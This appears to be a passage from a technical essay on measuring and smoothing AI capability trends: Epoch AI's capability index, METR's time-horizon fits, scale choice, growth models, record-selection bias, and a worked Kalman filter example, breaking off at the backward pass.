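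The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to published benchmark scores. It treats each benchmark as one large item with a score between 0 and 1. In September 2026 it covered 264 AI models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same equation as above, with the ECI as θ. The index uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, which combines broad initial assumptions with the scores to give a range of plausible values for every parameter.

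A benchmark's discrimination determines how steeply scores rise with capability. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but discriminations of 0.08 and 0.21. If an AI model improves from an ECI of 140 to 150, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Moving from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

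Epoch AI also estimates a noise level for each benchmark, σ_b, which is the standard deviation of scores around their expected value when that value is 50%. At an expected score μ, the standard deviation is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)). Dividing by the slope of the curve, aμ(1 − μ), converts it into ECI points:

standard deviation in ECI points ≈ 2σ_b / (a√(μ(1 − μ)))

If σ_b is 0.1, a single ARC-AGI score gives an estimate of the ECI with a standard deviation of 1.9 points at a score of 50% and 6.8 points at 98%. For WeirdML, the standard deviations are 5.0 and 17.9 points. *A benchmark is a sensor* plots such curves for several public benchmarks. Because scores near 0 or 1 are uninformative, Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

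Epoch AI fixes the zero and unit of the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two models have no error bands by definition, and every other model's band describes its position relative to them. An analyst who smooths the ECI should not take GPT-5's missing band to mean that its r is zero. Errors in the two anchors' results affect every other model's position on the scale, so the errors in the series are correlated.

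The index also takes each AI model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. This suits its aim of measuring the upper end of capability, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With five equally good settings and independent errors, the excess averages about 1.2 standard deviations of the error. AI models tested in more settings would therefore gain an advantage unrelated to their capability.

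A single number can't describe specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their statistical model predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests how well models interpret images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. A specialised AI model's estimated capability therefore depends on which benchmarks it was tested on.

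### Revised and retired tests

When a test changes, it is safest to treat the new version as a separate test. Epoch AI lists the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath separately, and if an AI model has scores on both, it uses only the score on the corrected version. Scores from models tested only on the original still help to place earlier models. Other benchmarks link the models tested on each version, so the two versions don't have to be equally hard for the index to work.

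A retired benchmark can stay in the fit in the same way. The ECI still includes WinoGrande and HellaSwag, early tests of common sense. Some systems need to have taken both the old tests and their replacements before the old ones were retired. Otherwise, the data contain no information about the distance between the two groups, and a smoother would estimate it from its growth assumptions alone.

Most AI models score near zero on a new benchmark at first. The curve is flat there, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their fit overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The first models to do moderately well on such a benchmark could look too capable until more results arrive.

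Epoch AI warns that new data can shift a model's value in the index even when the model's own scores have not changed, because all the values are fitted jointly. An analyst should therefore take a whole series from one edition of the index. Joining last year's values for old models to this year's values for new ones could make a revision look like growth.

The alternative is to keep the difficulties and discriminations fixed and estimate only the ability of each new system. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this for scores in particular fields, using benchmark parameters from the general index. Fixing the parameters keeps old values stable, but any error in those parameters stays in the series.

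### Using transcripts after saturation

Two systems may solve the same task in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 proposal, tests whether transcripts of correct solutions still contain information about capability. The researchers simulated saturation using past releases, counting a task as saturated if the three best AI models of the previous six months had all solved it. They then tried to predict how capable each newer AI model was on the harder tasks, using only correct transcripts from the saturated ones.

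The best method used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts, with earlier AI models of known capability as references. Over 16 newer AI models, its mean squared error was 0.26 on the item-response scale, 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline which predicts that every newer model will match the average of the earlier ones. Judging transcripts one at a time, or using features such as their length, did not significantly beat this baseline. The baseline is still easy to beat because it assumes no growth in capability. A smoother's forecast, which can include expected growth, would be harder to beat.

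The method also needs information that developers may withhold. Hiding the AI models' reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, and by similar factors in cybersecurity and science. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging did not improve on the baseline in four of ten historical periods. In early 2025, judges calibrated on AI models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such an error affects a whole generation of systems just as capability jumps, and a smoother that assumes gradual growth would tend to leave it uncorrected.

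### METR's time-horizon fit

METR gets its scale from outside the AI results. It measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled human needs for it, t, and an AI's ability by its 50% time horizon, h. In the notation above, d = ln(t) and θ = ln(h), so

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ln h − ln t)))

Here a measures how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% time horizon, the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/a). With a = 0.6, roughly the value that METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, a 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

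METR fits h and a separately for each AI, using only that AI's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR uses release dates only to plot the results. The exponential trend is therefore not a product of the fitting method. An analyst can also smooth the horizons over time without smoothing them twice, which would be a risk if they came from a joint fit that already included a time trend.

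A drawback of fitting each AI separately is that each slope comes from limited data. In his March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tested alternatives by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. A model with the same slope for every AI gave the best predictions.

The choice of curve matters most for the strongest systems. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet AIs occasionally fail them. Each such failure counts heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve becomes shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end. When Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled.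 Reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Barry also describes a mistake that METR corrected that month. The earlier fit penalized steep slopes. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A series that switched to the corrected values partway through could show a false fall in capability.

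### Noise in the task lengths

The human times are estimates too. METR usually takes the geometric mean of several people's times, which is the ordinary average on a logarithmic scale. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate. Barry calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging four human attempts would narrow the factor of 3 to about 1.6.

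This noise does not cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high. An AI that solves them gets too much credit, so Barry expects the noise to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable AIs. It should also lower 80% horizons in general, since those are more sensitive to long tasks that METR has recorded as short.

To estimate the effect, Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". He added extra noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve many times, and recorded how the horizon changed as the noise grew. He then extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate fell by 36%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With a common slope for all AIs, the estimate started lower, so it fell by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes.

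The extrapolation is fragile, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, which capped all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The SIMEX correction made little difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so if the correction is right, it lowers the growth rate as well as the latest estimates. If horizons double every four months, a 36% reduction in the newest horizon removes about two and a half months of apparent progress.

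METR's error bands do not include this source of error. Every AI attempts the same tasks with the same recorded lengths, so neither more runs nor more AIs would average it out.

### The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes

Even a perfectly timed task may be harder or easier for AI than its length suggests. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve, f, which can bend but never fall:

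logit(p) = α − βf(log₂ t)

Each AI has its own ability, α, while β and f are the same for all AIs. A fuller version of the model allows for dependence between runs. In that version, a task's difficulty can also differ from the value on the curve, and tasks from the same family differ from it in related ways. The fitted curve is flat in one region and close to linear elsewhere.

Both versions predicted results on unseen task families better than a straight-line model with a common slope on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era AIs, whose time horizons were 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the difference was too uncertain to establish. For the strongest AIs, the three models are almost the same.

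In the flat region, a small gain in ability changes the time horizon a lot, and so does a small error. If the curve is one-fifth as steep there as elsewhere, the same error in ability causes an error five times as large in the logarithm of the horizon, and the error variance r is 25 times as large. It is therefore better to smooth α and then convert the result to a time horizon.

METR's published horizons partly avoid this problem by accident. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Smoothing those logarithms is therefore close to smoothing on an ability scale. The burst of apparent progress in the easy range would show up mainly in horizons calculated with the corrected curve. The suite has no tasks beyond its present range, so whether the curve stays straight there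 is unknown.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

A growth rate is a change in capability divided by time, so it requires a unit that means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Critics of capability measures argue that no existing scale has such a unit. They say test results can rank systems, but the sizes of the gaps between them come from the analyst's assumptions.

Item response theory shows why. Take the formula with a = 1 and define a new scale on which ability is Θ = e^θ and difficulty is Δ = e^d. The formula becomes

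P(success) = Θ / (Θ + Δ)

Both scales predict the same success rates, so test results cannot distinguish between them. But a system that gains one unit of θ a year improves at a constant rate on the old scale and exponentially on the new one.

One reply is that the original scale has a useful meaning for the tasks in the test. If all tasks have a discrimination of 1, each extra unit of θ multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every task, whatever its difficulty. The ECI has no single multiplier because its benchmarks differ in discrimination. A gain of 10 points multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. This interpretation also leaves open how success on tests relates to broader capability.

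Time horizons are measured in hours, a physical unit with a true zero, but treating hours as a direct measure of capability has odd consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of just under 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of 12 hours. Measured in hours, that increase is larger than all the progress before it, though it is only about 1.3 doublings on a logarithmic scale. Using a logarithmic scale may well be sensible, but that choice doesn't follow from the unit being hours.

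Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in the ECI. Agreement between independent scales would support the claim of linearity, and Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. However, the two scales cover many of the same AI models and similar kinds of task, so a shift in what researchers test could distort both in the same way.

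Claims that progress has accelerated depend on the choice of scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The record-setting non-reasoning models range from about 126 to 138 and the reasoning models from about 137 to 162, so the two rates come from almost entirely different parts of the scale. Compressing the scale above 137 by a factor of 2.3 would preserve every ranking and remove the acceleration.

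Such a scale would look contrived unless the tests had also changed around that point. They may have changed if newer benchmarks focus on the skills that reasoning models were trained for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up in several measures but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. The evidence for faster progress is therefore stronger for programming and mathematics than for capability in general.

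Some conclusions, such as which system is more capable or when a system first reached a 50% success rate on a given set of tasks, are the same on any scale that keeps systems in the same order. Growth rates depend on the scale, so an analyst should report them in concrete terms, such as how long the odds of success on named tasks take to double. Rerunning the smoother on a second plausible scale would show whether an acceleration depends on the choice of scale. That choice also affects the smoothing, because steady growth with constant process variance on one scale becomes changing growth with changing variance on another.

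## Choosing how capability is allowed to grow

A growth model describes how capability at one date relates to capability at the next. It determines which movements in a series the smoother keeps and which it removes as error, so the same dip in scores can disappear under one growth model and remain almost intact under another. In the equations below, θ is on the scale of the measurement model, such as logits or the logarithm of the time horizon.

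### Random walks

The simplest growth model is a random walk:

θ_k = θ_(k−1) + w_k, where w_k has mean 0 and variance q

Capability at each date equals capability at the previous date plus an unpredictable change, w. Each change carries over to all later dates, and the best forecast for any future date is the latest estimate. If q = 0, capability is constant and the smoothed estimate is a weighted average of all the scores. A small q removes isolated peaks and dips that don't persist in later scores. This suits a deployed system that its developer may adjust slightly without announcing it, or the late checkpoints of a training run that has stopped improving.

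A plain random walk works badly for a series that rises steadily. It has no term for expected growth, so the growth ends up in the estimate of q. Suppose capability rises by an average of 0.4 logits a quarter and the unpredictable part of the change has a variance of 0.04. The average squared change is 0.4² + 0.04 = 0.20, five times the true process variance. An analyst who used that value would smooth too little, and the forecasts would still be too low. A random walk with drift adds the expected growth, μ:

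θ_k = θ_(k−1) + μ + w_k

This model smooths out variation in the pace of growth. It suits successive releases, as well as checkpoints from a period of steady improvement during training. Even a long series may give an imprecise estimate of μ. If there were no measurement error, the best estimate would be the total rise divided by the number of quarters, and the scores in between would not improve it. Over 16 quarters with q = 0.04, that estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.04/16), or 0.05 logits a quarter. Only a longer record would reduce this, so testing monthly over the same period would not help.

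### Unequal gaps between dates

Developers don't release AI models at regular intervals. If the unpredictable changes in different months are independent, their variances add up, so a gap of length Δ has

expected change = μΔ and variance = qΔ

where μ and q are now rates per unit of time. With q = 0.04 per quarter, the unpredictable change has a standard deviation of 0.12 logits over one month, 0.20 over three months and 0.40 over a year. An analyst who used the same variance for every gap would smooth too little between releases a fortnight apart and too much between releases a year apart.

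Time should be measured in units of whatever causes capability to change. For checkpoints, training steps are better than days, because a model doesn't improve while its training is paused. For a deployed system with a version log, the analyst can set the variance to zero between updates, so that capability can change only at an update.

### Slopes that drift and growth that slows

Growth can itself speed up or slow down. A local linear trend gives the slope its own random walk:

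θ(t + Δ) = θ(t) + μ(t)Δ + w

μ(t + Δ) = μ(t) + v

If the slope's variance grows by s per unit of time, v has variance sΔ and w has variance qΔ + sΔ³/3. The two are correlated, with covariance sΔ²/2, because an increase in the slope early in the gap raises the level by the end. Doubling the gap multiplies the slope's contribution to the level's variance by eight. If s = 0.0025, with time in quarters, that contribution has a standard deviation of 0.23 logits after one year and 0.65 after two.

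A local linear trend smooths away brief bursts of progress but follows a lasting acceleration, so it suits a long series of releases. In a short series, two lucky scores in a row can make the estimated slope too steep and the forecast too high.

Another option is growth that slows as capability approaches a limit, L:

θ(t + Δ) = L − (L − θ(t))e^(−λΔ) + w

In each unit of time, capability closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the limit L, apart from the random change w. This model suits checkpoints from late in a training run, when gains usually shrink, but it tends to treat a late burst of improvement as noise. For a series of model releases, L is hard to estimate. METR rejects a logistic trend for time horizons because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the limit. L is also separate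 from the maximum score on a test. The binomial-logit measurement model already accounts for scores that flatten near 100%, so adding L for that reason would correct for the ceiling twice.

### Fixed curves, breaks and jumps

In the models so far, a change at one date carries forward to the next. The alternative is a fixed curve, f, plus a separate deviation for each AI model:

θ_i = f(t_i) + u_i, where u_i has mean 0 and variance τ²

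Here t_i is the release date of AI model i. Suppose a release is one logit more capable than expected and the evaluator measures it precisely. Under a random walk, the forecast for the next release rises by about one logit. Under a fixed curve estimated from many earlier releases, the forecast hardly changes, because the deviation is specific to that AI model. The fixed curve suits releases from competing companies, since none starts from a rival's weights, and checkpoints that fluctuate around a steady trend. The smoother pulls each estimate towards the curve, most strongly when r is large compared with τ². An analyst can test the assumption that deviations are independent by checking whether neighbouring releases tend to deviate in the same direction.

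The curve can include a break at a date t*:

f(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t*)

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. For a deployed system, a sudden step at t* is usually more realistic than a change in slope. Both versions suit changes with a known date, such as a logged update or the introduction of a new training method, and both treat short-lived movements on either side as noise. If the analyst searches for the best-fitting date, some date will fit well by chance, so an ordinary significance test for c overstates the evidence.

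If the dates of the jumps are unknown, the analyst can draw w from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. The chance of a change larger than one logit is less than one in a million if w is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, but about 1.5% if w follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale. With the heavy-tailed distribution, the smoother flattens small changes and leaves large ones nearly intact. This suits a deployed system without a version log, although an outlier at the latest date can look like a jump until the next evaluation.

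### Fitting in two stages or one

An analyst can estimate capability from the scores first, then fit a growth curve to the estimates. METR did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers estimated each AI's time horizon separately, then used ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. The line implied a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

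The first-stage estimates contain no assumption about growth, so other researchers can fit any curve to them. But ordinary least squares gives precise and imprecise horizons the same weight. That matters little here because the precision of the horizons on a logarithmic scale doesn't vary much. In METR's January 2026 table, the upper end of each AI's interval is between 2.7 and 4.7 times the lower end. Kwa and colleagues found that weighting the points hardly changed the result.

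A joint fit estimates everything together:

P(results and abilities) = P(results | abilities, task difficulties) × P(abilities | growth curve)

A joint fit carries the full uncertainty in each ability into the trend, even in awkward cases such as perfect scores. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their separate stages lose some information and that a joint method could use the data more efficiently. But in a joint fit the growth curve also influences the ability estimates, which in turn influence the estimates of task difficulty, so a wrong curve can distort both sets of estimates as well as the trend.

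### A joint fit to METR's data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted METR's results jointly with a Bayesian item response model. Each task has its own discrimination and difficulty, and two further equations describe the difficulty of each task, d_j, and the ability of each AI, θ_i:

d_j = α + κ ln(t_j) + ε_j

θ_i = f(release date) + u_i

A task's difficulty depends on t_j, the time it takes a human, and on a random term for tasks that are harder or easier for AI than expected from their length. A one standard deviation increase in that term has the same effect as making the task 4.7 times longer. Each AI's ability is the value of a fixed curve plus a deviation specific to that AI.

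Moss tried four shapes for f. A straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon, since ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon. A quadratic allows growth to accelerate, a power law allows it to accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve has an upper limit. To compare them, Moss estimated how well each would predict results left out of the fit. The total scores differed by at most about 6 points on a log-probability scale, which Moss considers too little to choose between the curves. Their average squared prediction errors were also nearly identical, at 0.067.

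Under the straight line, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The forecasts for the 50% time horizon depend heavily on the shape:

| Curve | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
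| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval is calculated as if its curve were correct. The straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months at the lower threshold and by 31 months at the higher one, although they fit the past about equally well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed the estimate of that date from what the initial assumptions implied. All the intervals are too narrow because the fit treats the human task times as exact.

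Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of these curves would probably fit the earlier period badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would do best over the whole range. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data. The curves still fitted about as well as one another, but the AI models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible bend in the data that no single smooth curve captured well.

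A data science student who responded to Moss's post fitted a line with a break to find that bend. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. The student also combined this line with a straight one, using the weights that gave the best predictions, and the line with a break received 64% of the weight. The student described this as a lean towards a break, since the two lines fitted almost equally well.

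Moss also claimed that METR overstates 80% time horizons by roughly a factor of ten, which is doubtful. An AI may succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, but less often on a random task of that length, because unusually hard tasks reduce the average more than easy ones raise it. Moss thought METR's figures described the task of average difficulty. Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so its figures are closer to those for a random task, and Moss withdrew that part of the criticism. Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March 2026 note, had built his own Bayesian version, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's estimate of the variation in difficulty included errors in the lengths of tasks that no human had completed while being timed.

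Even a large error of this kind affects forecasts less than an error in the slope. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

### How the starting date changes the doubling time

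METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports doubling times for three starting dates and two versions of the task suite. The last column converts the new suite's figures into annual growth:

| AI models included | Old suite | New suite | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

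The new suite's full series uses old estimates for AI models released before 2023, which METR did not retest. The doubling time measured since 2023 is shorter with the new tasks because they lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the change is due to the test. These figures predate the downward correction to recent horizons described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Poleg's *Old/New*, using data to April 2026, gives METR's doubling times as about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023, so the difference between the two periods remained.

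A recent starting date makes sense if growth really did change, but it makes the slope much less certain. If n evenly spaced AI models cover a period of length T, and each deviates independently from a straight line with variance σ², then

Var(slope) ≈ 12σ² / (nT²)

Halving the period halves n as well as T, so the variance of the estimated slope is eight times as large and its standard deviation 2.8 times. Kwa and colleagues (2025) had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. They had little confidence in the faster trend for those years and recommended formally testing for a change in slope once there was more data.

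Using a window amounts to assuming a break at its starting date and discarding all earlier data. An analyst who picks the date after looking at the plot has searched for a break and runs the same risk of finding one by chance. A local linear trend reduces the influence of old data gradually, so no single date affects the result as much.

The growth trend can also depend on the success threshold. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the new estimates, adopts a doubling time of 3.5 months and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In the comments, one reader described a different pattern in the 80% horizons, which plateaued after GPT-4, grew rapidly, and then returned to the earlier slope after o3. Another thought measurement noise might explain the faster growth in recent 50% horizons. An acceleration that appears at only one threshold could result from how the success curve is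 fitted, because changing that curve often moves the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI tested in April 2026 whether progress had accelerated by comparing how well different curves predicted later data. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. The candidates, in order from the slowest implied growth to the fastest, were:

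| Curve | Equation for the measure y at time t |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for all others |
| Piecewise line | A single line, or a line with one break if the data support it |
| Line with logarithmic acceleration | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
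| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so the single line represents exponential growth in hours, and the exponential curve represents much faster growth. The hyperbola reaches infinity at t₀.

The test imitated forecasting:

1. Fit every curve to the earliest part of the series, with at least four or five points.
2. Predict the later scores and record the errors.
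3. Add the next point to the data and repeat.

Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. To test how stable each ranking was, it left out single observations or short blocks of data and checked whether a different curve came first.

The reasoning split performed best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single line did best. That benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard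 to detect.

This agrees with Moss's results better than it first appears to, because Moss places the bend roughly where METR's newer data begin, so a straight line can fit most of that series even if growth sped up around 2024. Neither analysis settles which curve to use for a forecast several years ahead. Epoch AI ranks curves by their accuracy over six months, and the leading curves can agree over that period and diverge later. Fitting a separate line for reasoning models also relies on hindsight, since nobody could have done it before the first ones appeared.

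### Fitted trends in system cards

Developers have begun to publish fitted trends in system cards, the reports that accompany new AI models. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a line with a break to its own version of the ECI, which includes many internal benchmarks. It tried the break at each of the three preceding models, and the slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on the results, the lowest ratio comes from a break at Claude Opus 4.5, where the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year.

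The range is wide because the later segment contains so few models. With the break at the model just before Mythos Preview, the new slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score, which is uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. Anthropic repeated the analysis at earlier release dates, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards but did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

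Later releases have given mixed evidence. Anthropic fitted a straight line through the scores of its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above it, within the error bars. If Mythos Preview had raised the level for all later models, as in a random walk, Opus 4.7 should have scored higher. Its return to the line fits a fixed curve with a separate deviation for each model, though the two models may also belong to different product tiers. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had an estimated score of 162.1, and Zvi describes it in *Claude Opus 5* as the first Opus model on the higher Mythos trend.

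### Why record-setting models bias the series upwards

Many trend analyses include only AI models that scored higher than every earlier one. High capability and favourable measurement error both help a model set a record, so the scores of record-setting models overstate their capability on average.

Suppose five equally capable AI models come out one after another, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.33 logits. On average, the highest score so far is right after the first model, but it is 0.19 logits too high after the second, 0.28 after the third, 0.34 after the fourth and 0.38 after the fifth. A chart of these record scores would show progress even though capability had not changed. The slope is biased as well as the level, because the first model is included whatever its error, while later models are included only if they beat the existing record.

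The bias is small when each release improves on the last by much more than the measurement error, because nearly every release then sets a record. Errors that all the AI models share don't add to the bias, since they don't change the models' ranking. The bias is worst when progress is slow and releases are frequent, because each release is another chance for a lucky score. More frequent releases can therefore look like faster progress.

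Epoch AI repeated its test on four versions of each series:

- models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- a daily series that rises in a straight line from one record to the next, which prevents frequent releases from looking like faster growth

Its main conclusions were the same for all four. However, both daily series are built from models that set records, so only the list of numbered releases avoids choosing models by their scores.

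Counting only models that advance the frontier can also hide a return to an earlier trend. Anthropic calculates its ratio of slopes this way, so the result for Opus 4.7 does not affect it. Anthropic (2026) likewise reports that Claude Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's score was too high, the models that could reveal this are the ones most likely to be left out.

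A better approach is to fit the growth model to all the AI models in a group chosen without looking at their scores, such as every developer's flagship releases. The analyst can then calculate the frontier from the fitted abilities. In a Bayesian fit, the analyst draws many plausible sets of abilities, records the highest ability at each date in each set, and reports the average and spread of those maxima. One lucky score then raises the estimated frontier less, because the fit has already pulled that AI model's estimate towards the trend.

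## Computing the filtered and smoothed estimates

A growth model and a measurement model together make a state-space model, and the estimates follow from it by arithmetic. For a random walk with drift, the calculation takes two passes through the scores. The forward pass comes from Kalman's *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960). Rauch, Tung and Striebel (1965), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimates of Linear Dynamic Systems*, added the equations that a computer applies in the backward pass. The model is

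θ_k = θ_(k−1) + μ + w_k, where w_k has variance q

y_k = θ_k + e_k, where e_k has variance r

The calculation treats w and e as normally distributed and all the errors as independent. Errors that several scores share need a different model.

### Predict, compare, update

Suppose the analyst has a filtered estimate for the previous quarter, m_(k−1), with variance P_(k−1). The first step predicts capability in the new quarter by adding the expected growth. The unpredictable part of the growth makes the prediction less certain than the estimate it came from:

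m⁻_k = m_(k−1) + μ

P⁻_k = P_(k−1) + q

The superscript minus marks a value calculated before the new score arrives. The second step subtracts the prediction from the score. The difference, y_k − m⁻_k, has variance P⁻_k + r because both the prediction and the score contain error.

The prediction and the score have independent errors, so the third step averages them with each weighted by its precision, the inverse of its variance:

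m_k = (m⁻_k / P⁻_k + y_k / r) / (1/P⁻_k + 1/r)

Multiplying the top and bottom by P⁻_k × r and rearranging gives the usual form of the Kalman filter:

m_k = m⁻_k + K_k (y_k − m⁻_k), where K_k = P⁻_k / (P⁻_k + r)

The gain, K_k, is the score's share of the total precision, where precision is the inverse of variance. The precisions of the prediction and the score add, so the new variance, P_k = (1 − K_k) P⁻_k, is smaller than the variance of either one.

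The formulas for K and P don't use the scores, so an analyst who knows q, r and the test dates could calculate every error band before running any tests. The bands are therefore just as narrow for a series that departs from the growth model as for one that follows it.

The filtered estimate and its variance contain all the information from earlier scores that the model uses, so each new score requires the same small amount of computation. *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023), a textbook, points out that this constant workload matters for sensors that produce data indefinitely. An AI evaluation series is usually short enough to solve for all dates at once, which gives the same estimates as processing the scores one at a time and then smoothing.

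### The forward pass for four scores

The quarterly scores from the beginning were 0.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.4 logits. We assume expected growth of μ = 0.30 logits a quarter, with q = 0.04 and r = 0.16. This r gives a single score a standard deviation of 0.40 logits, about what 25 independent tasks would give near a 50% success rate.

With no earlier information, the first filtered estimate is the first score, and its variance is r. The prediction for the second quarter is then 0.00 + 0.30 = 0.30, with variance 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The gain is 0.20/0.36 = 0.56. The score of 0.9 is 0.60 above the prediction, so the estimate rises by 0.56 × 0.60 = 0.33, to 0.63. The remaining quarters follow in the same way:

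| Quarter | Score | Prediction | Variance of prediction | Gap | Gain K | Filtered estimate | Variance of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | | | | | 0.00 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.129 | −0.43 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.04 | 0.111 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.19 | 0.066 |

The score fell by 0.4 in the third quarter, but the filtered estimate rose by 0.11. The expected growth was 0.30, and the lower-than-expected score offset about two-thirds of it.

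An analyst with prior knowledge of the system can start from that knowledge instead. Wang and colleagues started each pupil's series from the average and variance of reading ability in the pupil's school grade.

### The backward pass

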